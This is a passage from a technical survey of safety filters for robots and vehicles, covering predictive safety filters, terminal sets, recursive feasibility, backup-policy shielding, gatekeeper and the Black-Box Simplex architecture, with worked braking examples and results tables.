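In the dry-floor example, the robot is at 4.1 m and moving at 4 m/s, and its task policy would keep it rolling. The switching filter described earlier brakes at the full 2 m/s². The predictive safety filter brakes at about 1.5 m/s², the least that still lets the robot stop in time. By the next cycle the margin is gone and the filter has to brake fully. This is typical of the formulation, which delays as much of the intervention as it can because it counts only the deviation in the first action. The later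 actions in the plan can be anything safe, so the plan doesn't predict what the robot will do. As long as the policy behaves well, the robot never carries out more than the first step of any plan.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) with a weak motor. The angle had to stay between −60° and 185°, so the pendulum could overshoot upright by only 5°. Their terminal set contained low-speed states within 30° of hanging, where the pendulum stays safe without any torque. The filter therefore needed a feasible plan for getting the pendulum back down, even when it was near the top. The filter learned the model from data and planned only through states and actions where the model was sufficiently certain. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds of experience, the pendulum reached the upright position without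 having violated any limits. The same learning policy violated them when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

A filter can also modify a signal that changes more slowly than motor commands. *Shield-Loco* (2026) uses one on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to move planned footholds away from obstacles. The walking policy tracks the footholds 50 times a second while a separate computer optimises them in the background, so a late solution does not make the robot fall. The filter intervened less aggressively with the longer of two horizons because it accounted for obstacles earlier. All hardware runs succeeded.

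### A safe set that nobody computes

The states for which the filter's problem is feasible form a set. If the model is exact and the terminal set is safe, this is itself a safe set, because the robot always has a plan that ends in $\Omega_f$. For the robot and the wall, with a horizon of $T$ seconds, it is (apart from small effects of the time step)

$$\Big\{(d,v) : d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} \ \text{ and }\ v \le aT \Big\}.$$

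The first condition defines the maximal safe set that HJ reachability computes. The second arises because the robot has to come to rest within the horizon. With $a = 2$ m/s² and $T = 5$ s, the set of states that meet both conditions matches the maximal safe set for all speeds up to 10 m/s. With no horizon, only the terminal set would remain, so planning enlarges a small, simple safe set into a useful one.

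*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictive filter's safe set as implicit, consisting of the states from which a backup trajectory exists, whereas HJ reachability computes its set explicitly. An implicit set never goes out of date. When an obstacle appears, the set changes at once, and the next time the robot solves the optimisation problem, the result shows whether the one state it needs to check is still in the set.

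The predictive filter's optimisation problem also grows more slowly with the number of state variables than the HJ table does. The race car from the earlier example has five state variables and two actions, so a 20-step plan has 140 unknowns, compared with 159 million entries in the HJ table. A drone with twelve state variables and four rotors has 320 unknowns for a plan of the same length. But the predictive filter has to solve its problem at every cycle, while the HJ filter only looks up its answer. If the dynamics and constraints are linear, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle reliably. For most robots the problem is nonconvex, and a solver may find only a local solution or none.

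Engineers can also plot an explicit set before deployment to see, for example, whether the robot will be able to get through a doorway at a reasonable speed, whereas with an implicit set they have to test many states one by one. The value function also measures how much safety margin is left, while the predictive safety filter returns a deviation of zero whether the robot has ten metres to spare or one centimetre.

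### Simulating one backup instead of searching for a plan

A monitor can show that a safe plan exists with less computation by keeping one fallback policy ready and simulating it. Three filters do this with a fallback called a backup policy, which must bring the robot into a terminal set and keep it there.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses the simplest rule. The filter simulates one step of the task policy and then up to $N$ steps of the backup policy. If the simulated robot reaches the terminal set without entering the failure set, the filter passes the task policy's action. Otherwise the robot executes the backup policy, which the filter already checked at the previous cycle. Computing time grows linearly with $N$, and if the simulation takes too long, the filter can count it as failed without loss of safety. For a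 running robot, the terminal set might be standing upright and the backup policy a learned manoeuvre for coming to a stop. The robot rarely has to stop completely, because the filter returns control to the task policy as soon as it passes the check again.

Backup control barrier functions use the same simulation to adjust the action. The filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and records the safety margin at points along the trajectory. It then looks for the action closest to the proposed one that does not make any of these margins shrink too fast, and the limit is stricter for smaller margins. For many robots this is a quadratic program whose only unknown is a single action, although its constraints require derivatives of the whole simulated trajectory. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, compared the resulting safe sets with those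 from HJ reachability and found that a good backup policy often gives a safe set close to the maximal one.

In the third method, gatekeeper, the filter also sets the time to switch from the task policy to the backup policy. It builds candidate trajectories that follow the task policy and then the backup policy. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) defines these candidates for teams of aircraft. The filter selects the candidate with the latest switch among those that are safe and end in the terminal set.

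How much these filters lose by not searching depends on the backup policy. In front of a wall, full braking is the best manoeuvre, so simulating it gives the same result as optimising. If the obstacle is a narrow post, a shielding filter whose backup policy is to brake still intervenes 4 m away, although the robot could safely come closer and steer around the post. A predictive safety filter would find that plan. Any trajectory that a simulating filter accepts is also a solution to the predictive filter's problem, provided that both use the same terminal set and the horizon is long enough. The predictive filter should therefore never reject an action that a simulating filter would accept, unless its solver fails.

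### When the backup manoeuvre decides

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare the three simulating methods by the states in which each filter does not override the task policy. They prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, because shielding tests one switching time, the next control cycle, and gatekeeper tests that one and many later ones. Gatekeeper also accepts the states in which the backup barrier filter is inactive, except some at the edge of that region.

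The proof also explains a kind of needless intervention that they call "safety evaluation on backup". A filter of this type checks whether the backup manoeuvre is possible, not whether the task policy is about to do something dangerous. In one of their simulations, a car drives along a clear lane. Its backup policy is to move to an empty lane farther over, but another car is travelling in the lane between. Staying in lane is safe, but shielding and the backup barrier filter start the lane change anyway because their certificates depend on that manoeuvre. Gatekeeper finds that the car can stay in its lane for several seconds and change lanes later, so it does not intervene.

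The other scene is a narrow hallway with a pocket at the side. The robot must reach the far end while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy is to hide in the pocket.

| Filter | Hallway: task policy in control | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: time per step | Highway: task policy in control | Highway: time per step |
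|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.3 ms | 100% | 3.0 ms |

With shielding or the backup barrier filter, the robot retreats to the pocket every time the obstacle approaches and never gets past it. With gatekeeper, the robot hides once, leaves as soon as the filter finds a later switching time that is still safe, and reaches the goal. Testing the switching times in parallel reduces gatekeeper's computation time to that of shielding.

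These are averages over five simulated trials in scenes that suit gatekeeper well, and Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, helped develop gatekeeper. The ordering between shielding and gatekeeper follows from the proof, however, so it doesn't depend on the scenes. Gatekeeper also needs a longer forecast. In the hallway it considers up to 10 s of the task policy followed by 12 s of the backup, so it relies on knowing the obstacle's position up to 22 s ahead. That is easy in a simulation where the obstacle follows a fixed pattern, but much harder with a pedestrian. Kim and colleagues did not test an optimising filter. A predictive safety filter might need a horizon of 220 steps to match gatekeeper's candidates in the hallway.

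A single backup policy can also become unsuitable when conditions change. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several policies in parallel, because the simulation of one may end in a violation even though another available policy would keep the robot safe. Banerjee, Biswas and Rahmani (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let a local planner choose the recovery action, because backup policies that don't account for the task tend to undo the robot's progress. Both changes make shielding more like optimisation, which it was meant to avoid.

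### Policies that propose several manoeuvres

A predictive safety filter stays as close as possible to one proposal, which is a problem if that proposal can't work. If a policy proposes driving to a parking space behind a wall, the closest safe behaviour may be to stop in front of the wall and stay there. Many learned policies have alternatives, such as a different parking space, but a filter that receives only the top-ranked proposal can't use them.

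Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all the alternatives at once. The policy proposes $M$ trajectories $\mu_m$, each with a weight $\alpha_m$ and a covariance $\Sigma_m$ that says how far the filter may reasonably stray from it. Together they form a mixture of Gaussian distributions over trajectories. The filter looks for the safe trajectory that is most probable under this mixture:

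$$\min\; -\log \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}\big(x_{0:H|k};\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m\big).$$

When the constraints rule out the most heavily weighted manoeuvre, the search excludes trajectories near it and can select another manoeuvre without a separate switching rule. The filter solves only one optimisation problem per cycle, however many manoeuvres the policy proposes.

Jun and Joa tested it on a simulated car in a 30 by 20 m parking area with four goals and a learned policy for each. They ran each of 50 starting states in two layouts, one with a wall blocking the side that the policy initially prefers and one with that side open. The car succeeded if it got within 1.5 m of any goal in 50 s without a collision. One baseline filtered only the manoeuvre with the highest weight. The other filtered all four manoeuvres separately and executed the result with the highest predicted return over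 the horizon. All the filters ran with horizons of 10 and 20 steps (1 and 2 s).

| Layout | Horizon | Highest-weight manoeuvre only | Four filtered separately | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred side blocked | 10 steps | 0/50 | 0/50 | 48/50 |
| Preferred side blocked | 20 steps | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
| Preferred side open | 10 steps | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
| Preferred side open | 20 steps | 50/50 | 17/50 | 49/50 |

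The baselines failed by stopping, and none of the three filters caused a collision. In the open layout, the longer horizon raised the simplest filter's successes from 0 to 50. With that horizon, the simplest filter also achieved a higher average return there than the mixture filter (382 against 360), so considering every alternative is not always best. With four manoeuvres and 20 steps, the mixture filter took about 80 ms per cycle on a desktop computer, which is less than the model's time step of 100 ms. Filtering the manoeuvres separately took 237 ms in the blocked layout and 351 ms in the open one.

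The absence of collisions is less impressive than the success rates, because the obstacles don't move and the modelled car reaches its commanded speed after one time step, so it can stop within about 0.3 m. Jun and Joa's filter has no terminal condition, and they say it does not guarantee recursive feasibility, the property that a solution now implies a solution at every later step. The lack of this guarantee could matter a great deal with a heavier car or moving obstacles.

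### What an infeasible problem can mean

When the solver reports that the problem is infeasible even with the first action free, the robot may really be in danger. At 6 m from the wall and 4 m/s on the wet floor, every plan ends in a collision, so a correct solver will find no plan that satisfies the constraints.

But the terminal condition may also be too strict. Suppose the horizon is only 2.5 s. On a dry floor this is enough at 4 m/s, since the robot can stop in 2 s. On the wet floor it can lose only 2.5 m/s within the horizon, so it can't come to rest in time and the problem is infeasible, even if the wall is 100 m away. The monitor would then raise a false alarm over a change that MPC could handle with a 5 s horizon.

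The solver can also fail to find a safe plan when one exists. Solvers for nonconvex problems usually start from a guess and improve it step by step. If the guess passes an obstacle on the left, where the gap is too narrow, the solver may stop without trying the right. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) cites such failures, which can occur without warning, as a reason to simulate trajectories instead.

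The previous cycle helps to tell these cases apart. If the robot had a safe plan then, the model is accurate and nothing has changed, the rest of that plan is still safe, so infeasibility does not mean danger. Wabersich and Zeilinger's original algorithm then solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter, for which the rest of the old plan is a solution. If something has changed, the robot can solve the problem without the terminal condition. A solution shows that the difficulty is in reaching the terminal set, and that the robot can avoid failure for the length of the horizon, though not necessarily afterwards.

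If the robot is actually outside the feasible set, the basic filter returns no action. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) therefore allows the plan to violate the state constraints by amounts called slacks. The method first computes the smallest slacks that make the problem solvable, then runs the usual filter with the constraints loosened by those amounts. For the robot 6 m from the wall, the best plan brakes fully and stops 2 m too late, so the final slack is 2 m. This matches the true safety value of −2 and gives some indication of how unsafe the state is, which a yes-or-no answer does not. The robot still hits the wall, but braking reduces its impact speed from 4 m/s to 2 m/s.

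A robot can recover from violating many constraints. For example, a car that has drifted over a lane marking can drive back. Adding slack variables to the constraints does not by itself guarantee this recovery. Wabersich and Zeilinger guarantee it by tightening the constraints progressively along the plan and replacing the terminal condition with a barrier function that is also defined outside the terminal set. The total slack penalty then falls from one cycle to the next until the robot is back in the safe set, provided that the robot starts within a certain region around that set and no further disturbances occur.

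## Keeping a fallback plan ready at every step

Without a terminal condition, an MPC monitor can keep approving actions after a collision has become unavoidable. In the earlier example, the robot is 3.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and the horizon is 1 s. Its plan can end 0.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s, where it would need 1 m to stop. Replanning does not prevent the collision, even if the robot brakes as hard as it can from the start. The solver finds valid plans at 0.1 s and 0.2 s but none at 0.3 s, and the robot hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

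A longer horizon only moves the problem to higher speeds. With a 5 s horizon, it begins above 10 m/s. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of how self-driving cars prepare for sudden events, also notes that a finite plan alone guarantees nothing about what happens after it ends. The review's remedy is the terminal condition, $x_{H|k} \in \Omega_f$.

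### Where a plan may end

The terminal set has to be a safe set, and the designer must supply a terminal policy $\pi_f$ that keeps the robot inside it without exceeding the motor limits.

| Robot | Terminal set | Terminal policy | Safe as long as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | At rest, clear of obstacles | Keep the brakes on | Nothing runs into it |
| Quadcopter | Close to hovering on the spot | Correct small deviations | The battery lasts |
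| Fixed-wing aircraft | On a loiter circle in clear air | Keep circling | The fuel lasts |
| Car in traffic | Stopped in its lane or on the shoulder | Keep the brakes on | Traffic behind can stop too |
| Car on a motorway | Following at a safe distance | Adaptive cruise control | The car ahead brakes no harder than assumed |

"Forever" holds only inside the model, as the last column shows. A quadcopter whose model leaves out the battery can hover indefinitely.

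For quadcopters, *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) derives the terminal policy from a linear approximation of the dynamics around an equilibrium. The approximation is accurate only near that point, so the terminal set must also stay near it. Because fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, suggest sending a group of them onto circles that do not intersect, which gives people time to step in.

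A car's fallback plan can end in several ways. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a large language model, lets a motorway plan end by switching on an adaptive cruise controller with a correctness proof. Zheng and colleagues describe a merging planner whose terminal set has two separate parts, one for merging ahead of another vehicle and one for merging behind it. They warn that these guarantees usually depend on other drivers behaving as modelled, for instance by obeying traffic rules. If other drivers don't, the emergency manoeuvre could itself cause a collision.

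The size of the terminal set determines how far ahead the robot has to plan. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, points out that a smaller terminal set also shrinks the set of states from which the planning problem has a solution. If the terminal set is already the maximal safe set, planning adds no further states, but the designer must first compute that set.

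In the wall example, a robot moving at 4 m/s needs a horizon of at least 2 s if its plans must end at rest. If the designer adds to the terminal set all states with $v \le 2$ m/s and $d \ge v^2/4$, from which the robot can still brake in time, a horizon of 1 s is enough because the robot only has to slow to 2 m/s within the plan. The monitor also correctly rejects the plan that ends 0.5 m from the wall. But the condition $d \ge v^2/4$ assumes the robot can brake at 2 m/s². On a wet floor, it admits states from which the robot would crash, while standing still remains safe. Designers can also learn a larger terminal set from data, but that set may also be invalid when conditions change.

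### Why the next plan always exists

A terminal set also gives recursive feasibility, so a solvable planning problem stays solvable. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one. Suppose that at cycle $k$ the robot has a valid plan with actions $u^*_{0|k}, \dots, u^*_{H-1|k}$ and predicted states $x^*_{0|k}, \dots, x^*_{H|k}$. It executes $u^*_{0|k}$. For cycle $k+1$, drop this action, keep the others in order, and append the terminal policy's action:

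$$\big(u^*_{1|k},\; u^*_{2|k},\; \dots,\; u^*_{H-1|k},\; \pi_f(x^*_{H|k})\big).$$

This candidate satisfies every constraint of the new problem:

- If the model is exact, the robot is now in the predicted state $x^*_{1|k}$, where the candidate starts.
- The first $H-1$ actions take the robot through $x^*_{2|k}, \dots, x^*_{H|k}$. The old plan already satisfied the constraints along this stretch.
- The appended action respects the motor limits and takes the robot from one state in $\Omega_f$ to another, so the candidate ends in the terminal set.

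The problem at cycle $k+1$ therefore has at least one solution, and the same argument applies at $k+2$ and every cycle after that.

In the wall example, with steps of 0.1 s and a horizon of 50 steps, a robot 9 m from the wall might plan to roll for 12 steps, brake for 20 and stand still for 18. It would stop 0.2 m from the wall. One step later, the candidate plan is to roll for 11 steps, brake for 20 and stand still for 19.

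The proof does not depend on the cost function, so it still holds for the predictive safety filter, whose cost changes at every cycle with the task policy's proposal. It guarantees a solution when the optimizer is free to choose the first action. The robot therefore always has a safe action, though it may not be the one the task policy proposed.

| Assumption | What the proof needs it for | Example of a failure |
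|---|---|---|
| Exact model, no disturbances | The robot reaches the predicted state | A gust of wind |
| Unchanged failure set and motor limits | The rest of the old plan is still allowed | A door closes |
| Invariant terminal set | The appended step is safe | A parcel makes the quadcopter too heavy for its hover controller |
| A valid plan at the start | The induction has a first step | The filter starts up when the robot is already too fast |

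The tutorial *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same argument and adds that disturbances, state estimation errors, changing constraints and incomplete solves all need further analysis. Incomplete solves are a problem even when every assumption in the table holds, because the proof shows that a solution exists but not that the solver will find it in time.

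### When the solver returns nothing

If the solver fails, the robot can execute the candidate from the proof, since this requires no optimisation. It stores the rest of its last valid plan, executes one action per cycle and switches to the terminal policy when the plan runs out. Suppose the solver in the wall example stops returning solutions after half a second, when the robot is 7 m from the wall. The stored plan still contains seven steps of rolling, so the robot rolls for another 0.7 s, then brakes and stops 0.2 m from the wall as planned. If the solver recovers before the robot brakes, a new plan replaces the old one and the robot may never have to brake.

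*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves that this works for any number of consecutive failures. Its controller counts the cycles since the last solution, uses the count to pick the next stored action, and resets the count to zero when the solver succeeds again.

The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger relies on the stored plan for safety even with a perfect solver. The terminal policy must keep the robot safe from any state in the terminal set, but it need not keep the robot inside that set. A pendulum near its hanging position, for example, may swing slightly out of the terminal set and back without coming close to its limits. Shifting the old plan by one step and appending a step of the terminal policy can therefore produce a plan that ends outside the terminal set, and the full-length problem may have no solution even though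 the robot is safe. In that case, the filter follows the rest of the old plan and then the terminal policy.

A stored plan is useful only if it extends well beyond the moment when the next one is due. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020) applies this to a robot arm. Each plan lasts $t_f$ seconds, and the planner has $t_{\text{plan}}$ seconds to find the next one. The difference $t_f - t_{\text{plan}}$ is long enough for the arm to stop from its maximum joint speeds, so every plan can include a braking manoeuvre. If the planner finds nothing in time, the arm continues with the old plan and comes to a stop.

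*Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) requires that a mobile robot be able to stop within the region already shown to be free of collisions, though its planned trajectories do not necessarily include braking. The method uses this requirement to derive how far ahead the robot must plan and how far its sensors must reach.

Switching to the stored plan can be abrupt. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) softens the switch for a car whose view is partly blocked. When the desired trajectory fails the safety check, the planner gradually shifts the intended acceleration towards that of the stored emergency trajectory until the result passes. In the worst case, it uses the emergency trajectory itself. If the designer makes emergency manoeuvres gentler, the car will need them more often,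 because it has to start braking earlier.

Gatekeeper, the filter that searches for the latest safe time to switch to its backup policy, also stores a trajectory. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, it keeps the stored trajectory if it finds no valid new candidate. That trajectory may begin with a long stretch of the task policy, which averaged 6 s in Kim and colleagues' hallway experiment, compared with 0.06 s for model predictive shielding. Gatekeeper can therefore let the task policy continue for several cycles without a new search if the forecast is right.

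Following the stored plan to its end also guarantees that the robot reaches the terminal set. Replanning at every cycle does not guarantee this, because each new plan may again schedule the stop 5 s ahead, so the robot keeps moving. Its owner usually wants it to keep moving, but after a serious fault it has to stop. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat emergency stops as a separate problem, in which the vehicle must reach a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped on the shoulder, within a finite time.

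### Checking plans from an unverified planner

A stored plan's safety depends on its contents, whichever program produced it. Mehmood and colleagues base their Black-Box Simplex Architecture on this. The older Simplex architecture has an untrusted task policy, a verified backup controller and a verified monitor that switches between them. The hard part is verifying the backup controller, and there is no standard way to construct such a controller for nonlinear systems. In the black-box version, only the monitor and the system model have to be correct, so the fallback planner can be a neural network or an MPC solver that sometimes fails.

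In each cycle, the task policy proposes an action and the fallback planner proposes a sequence that begins with it. The monitor checks the whole sequence, by simulation if the model is exact or by computing all reachable states if the model includes disturbances. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one. The robot then removes the first action from the stored sequence and executes it.

A sequence passes only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the robot avoids failure during the sequence and would continue to avoid it if it then repeated the last action forever. This requirement serves the same purpose as a terminal set. The safety proof uses the same induction as the earlier theorem on safety filters, because the monitor replaces a permanently safe sequence only with another permanently safe one. If a check is late, the robot stays safe by continuing with its current sequence.

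This guarantee, like the earlier one, does not ensure that the system is useful, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem that gives conditions under which the task policy always stays in control. Every action of the task policy must leave a permanently safe continuation, the planner must always find one, and the monitor must always recognise it. Real components will meet these conditions only some of the time, so experiments are needed to determine how often the system overrides the task policy.

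Their first case study simulates robots that start on a circle of radius 10 and cross to the opposite side. MPC produces both the task actions and the fallback plans, with a horizon of ten steps of 0.3 s, and the researchers stopped the solver early to cause errors. At step 11 of a run with seven robots, the planner proposed an unsafe sequence in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored fallback plan kept the robots apart. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724, above the limit of 1.7.

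For seven robots with 28 state variables in total, a laptop computed the reachable states for these checks in about 1.5 ms with uncertain sensors and 2 ms with disturbances.

The monitor's test for what happens after the last action must be designed as carefully as any terminal set. For the robots, the test requires that their straight-line paths do not cross after the sequence ends, which is not quite enough as described. Two robots approaching each other on parallel lines 0.5 apart would pass this test but come much closer than the limit of 1.7 allows. The fallback planner makes such an ending unlikely because it sends the robots outwards from the circle, but the safety theorem assumes that the monitor would detect it.

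The second case study uses simulated F-16s, each with 16 state variables, that fly towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. Their fallback planner consists of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that researchers have mostly analysed for encounters between two aircraft. The monitor requires a separation of 1,500 feet and accepts a sequence only if the aircraft end up flying almost level, with the distance between every pair growing for several seconds. This ending is more convincing than the robots' because two aircraft on straight courses at constant speed keep moving apart once they start to.

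| Aircraft | Diameter of circle | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With fifteen, the monitored aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

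A margin of half a foot is reassuring only if the model is exact, as it was in this simulation. Computing time could also be a problem. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so if it simulated fifteen in turn, it could check only about 7 s of flight in the 2 s between decisions. Crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. A real system would probably need faster code or parallel computation to replace its stored sequences often enough.

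### Leaving long-term safety for a while

Requiring a lasting guarantee at every step can trigger many needless interventions, especially if the guarantee comes from a simplified model. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this requirement for a simulated racing car that a neural network steers along a series of waypoints, and combines two monitors.

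The long-term monitor consists of arithmetic conditions from an offline proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. If an action meets them, the car can still reach its next waypoint at an acceptable speed. The check is very fast, but it doesn't account for the track's edges or tyre slip. The short-term monitor computes a set that contains every position the car could reach within a short horizon, and raises an alarm if the set overlaps an obstacle or leaves the track.

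| Zone | Long-term monitor | Short-term monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Passes | Passes | The neural network drives |
| Yellow | Fails | Passes | The network drives while the system prepares a recovery target |
| Red | Passes or fails | Fails | An MPC controller steers towards the recovery target |

While the car is in the yellow zone, the system samples steering and acceleration commands close to the last safe command and looks for a predicted state that passes both monitors. If several states qualify, it stores the one nearest the waypoint. At the next cycle, it repeats the search from the stored state. When the car is about to enter the red zone, the MPC controller takes the most recently stored state as its target.

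On an L-shaped track, the long-term monitor repeatedly raised alarms while the car drove close to the centre line. Some occurred just after the car passed a waypoint, others when it gently corrected its course. The short-term monitor raised none, so the network kept control throughout. On two tracks with bends that were not in the network's training data, the car ran off the road when the network drove alone, but stayed on with the monitors and the MPC controller. In a test with three moving obstacles, the MPC controller took over near the first one and the car avoided all three.

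This reduces the number of interventions but gives up the lasting guarantee. In the yellow zone, the car is proven safe only until the end of the short horizon, like the robot 3.5 m from the wall. The long-term monitor's alarm may be a false alarm caused by the simplified model, but the short-term monitor cannot prove that it is false.

Mehmood and colleagues store a fallback plan, made of actions that they have checked from the robot's current state. Lin and colleagues store only a target state, so the MPC controller still has to find a way to reach it from wherever the car is by then. They acknowledge that the controller may only get as close to the target as possible, that finding a new target depends on sampling, and that they have not established recursive feasibility for the controller. A checked fallback plan from the yellow zone to a terminal set would solve this problem, while still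 letting the system ignore false alarms about waypoints.

### Fallback plans and fallback policies

A fallback plan can suit the situation exactly, like the plan that steers round the narrow post in the earlier example, whereas the designer of a fallback policy has to choose a manoeuvre in advance.

But a plan covers only the states its planner predicted. Suppose the robot's stored plan is to brake for 2 s from 4 m/s, stop 1 m from the wall and then command zero acceleration, like the sequences in the multi-robot study. If the brakes deliver 1.9 m/s² instead of 2, the robot is still moving at 0.2 m/s when the braking ends, 0.8 m from the wall. The plan contains no more braking, so the robot rolls into the wall four seconds later. The policy "brake whenever you are moving" would have stopped it after about one more centimetre.

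The reachable sets in the multi-robot study have the same weakness. They grow along the sequence because its fixed commands don't correct an initial error. Replanning at every cycle normally corrects this error, since each new plan starts from the measured state. But when the solver fails, the robot has to rely on the stored plan and loses this feedback.

A fallback can combine a plan with a policy. A plan that ends in a terminal set switches to a policy at its last step. In the F-16 study, the fallback planner instead uses a policy to generate the plan. It runs the collision avoidance networks repeatedly on the model and records the resulting sequence of commands. This turns an unverified policy into a plan that the monitor can check for the current situation.

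Contingency MPC plans for several possible developments at once. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a car approaches an intersection where another vehicle may or may not give way. The car's plan has a shared beginning followed by two branches, one that crosses and one that stops. The car executes the shared part until it is clear which case applies, and each branch can end in its own terminal set. This branching plan adapts to new information as a policy does, but only for the developments that the planner included. Branching on every possible disturbance at every step makes the plan grow exponentially with the horizon, so planners usually limit the branching to a few events.

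## Changes that invalidate the fallback plan

A safe plan is guaranteed at every cycle only because the robot can reuse the rest of the previous one, so the guarantee fails once something blocks that plan. Replanning may find another safe plan, but one isn't guaranteed to exist.

### What a change does to the old plan

Suppose the robot is again 9 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s, with brakes that deliver 2 m/s². Its plan is to roll for 12 steps of 0.1 s, brake for 20 more, and stop after 8.8 m.

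| What the robot discovers | Old plan | Safe plans available |
|---|---|---|
| The wall is 12 m away, not 9 m | Still safe | The old one and many others |
| A crate 8.9 m ahead | Still safe, stops 0.1 m short | The old one and others |
| A crate 6 m ahead | Hits the crate at 3.3 m/s | Roll for at most 5 more steps, then brake |
| A crate 3 m ahead | Hits the crate at 4 m/s | None |

If a change only relaxes the constraints, the old plan stays valid and so does the guarantee. A new obstacle may also leave the old plan valid, and the robot can check this against the new map without any optimisation. If the check fails, the robot has no valid stored plan and depends on its solver in that cycle.

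No controller can avoid the crate 3 m ahead if the corridor is too narrow for swerving. Even if the robot brakes fully at once, it hits the crate a second later at

$$v = \sqrt{4^2 - 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3} = 2 \text{ m/s}.$$

A longer horizon or a better value function would not have prevented this collision. The robot could have avoided it only by driving at about 3.5 m/s or less before the crate appeared, so it has to plan for such changes before they happen.

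Carson, Açıkmeşe and colleagues built this kind of caution into MPC in 2008, in *A Robust Model Predictive Control Algorithm with a Reactive Safety Mode*. Earlier methods guaranteed safety at the end of the horizon and assumed that the constraints would not change before then. Their algorithm adds a safety mode, a policy designed offline that the vehicle can switch to at any moment. An extra constraint keeps every planned state close enough to a resting state for this policy to hold the vehicle inside a fixed zone. If the zone reaches 1 m ahead of the robot in the example, the robot may drive at no more than 2 m/s and can then handle any static obstacle that appears more than 1 m away. The extra constraint makes the standard mode more conservative, which in this example halves the speed.

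### Stopping within known free space

Many obstacles that appear suddenly were already there, behind a corner or out of sensor range. A robot can keep them from invalidating its fallback plan by treating unseen space as occupied, so that new observations can only relax its constraints.

The braking filter of Hsu and colleagues for unmapped buildings allows an action only if the robot can still stop afterwards inside $W_k$, the space it has seen to be free by cycle $k$.

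The safety proof uses the same induction as the general theorem on safety filters, starting with the robot at rest in known free space. After an action passes at cycle $k$, braking will stop the robot inside $W_k$. The building does not change, so

$$W_k \subseteq W_{k+1}.$$

The stopping manoeuvre therefore also lies inside $W_{k+1}$, so braking is still safe at the next cycle. The same argument applies to an MPC planner whose plans must end at rest inside $W_k$.

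The proof assumes that the robot knows its own position and dynamics exactly and that its perception never labels occupied space as free. A glass door could violate the last assumption.

This rule ties the robot's speed to how far it can see. With a clear view of $R$ metres and a control cycle of 0.1 s, the robot may keep rolling at speed $v$ only if

$$0.1\,v + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R.$$

For $a = 2$ m/s², the speed limit is 3.8 m/s with a view of 4 m and 1.8 m/s at a blind corner with a view of 1 m.

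### Predicting where others could be

Free space can shrink when people move. To keep the guarantee, the robot has to set aside the space that a person could enter before its plan ends. If a person walks at no more than 2 m/s, then after two seconds they could be anywhere within 4 m of their present position, so the plan must avoid that whole disc at that time. One second later, the robot measures the person's position again. The person has moved at most 2 m, and the new prediction for the same moment is a disc with a radius of 2 m around the new position. This disc lies entirely inside the old one, so any plan that avoided the old disc also avoids the new one.

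Batkovic, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, turn this into a general condition. Let $\mathcal{F}_{n|k}$ be the failure set at step $n$ as predicted at cycle $k$. They require

$$\mathcal{F}_{n|k+1} \subseteq \mathcal{F}_{n|k} \quad \text{for every future step } n,$$

so predictions may become less restrictive as information arrives, but never more. The rule for known free space is a special case. To meet the condition with a limited sensor range, the planner can keep every plan within that range and assume that a new obstacle could appear at its edge at any time. Batkovic and colleagues consider the condition unavoidable, because without it no method can rule out a violation.

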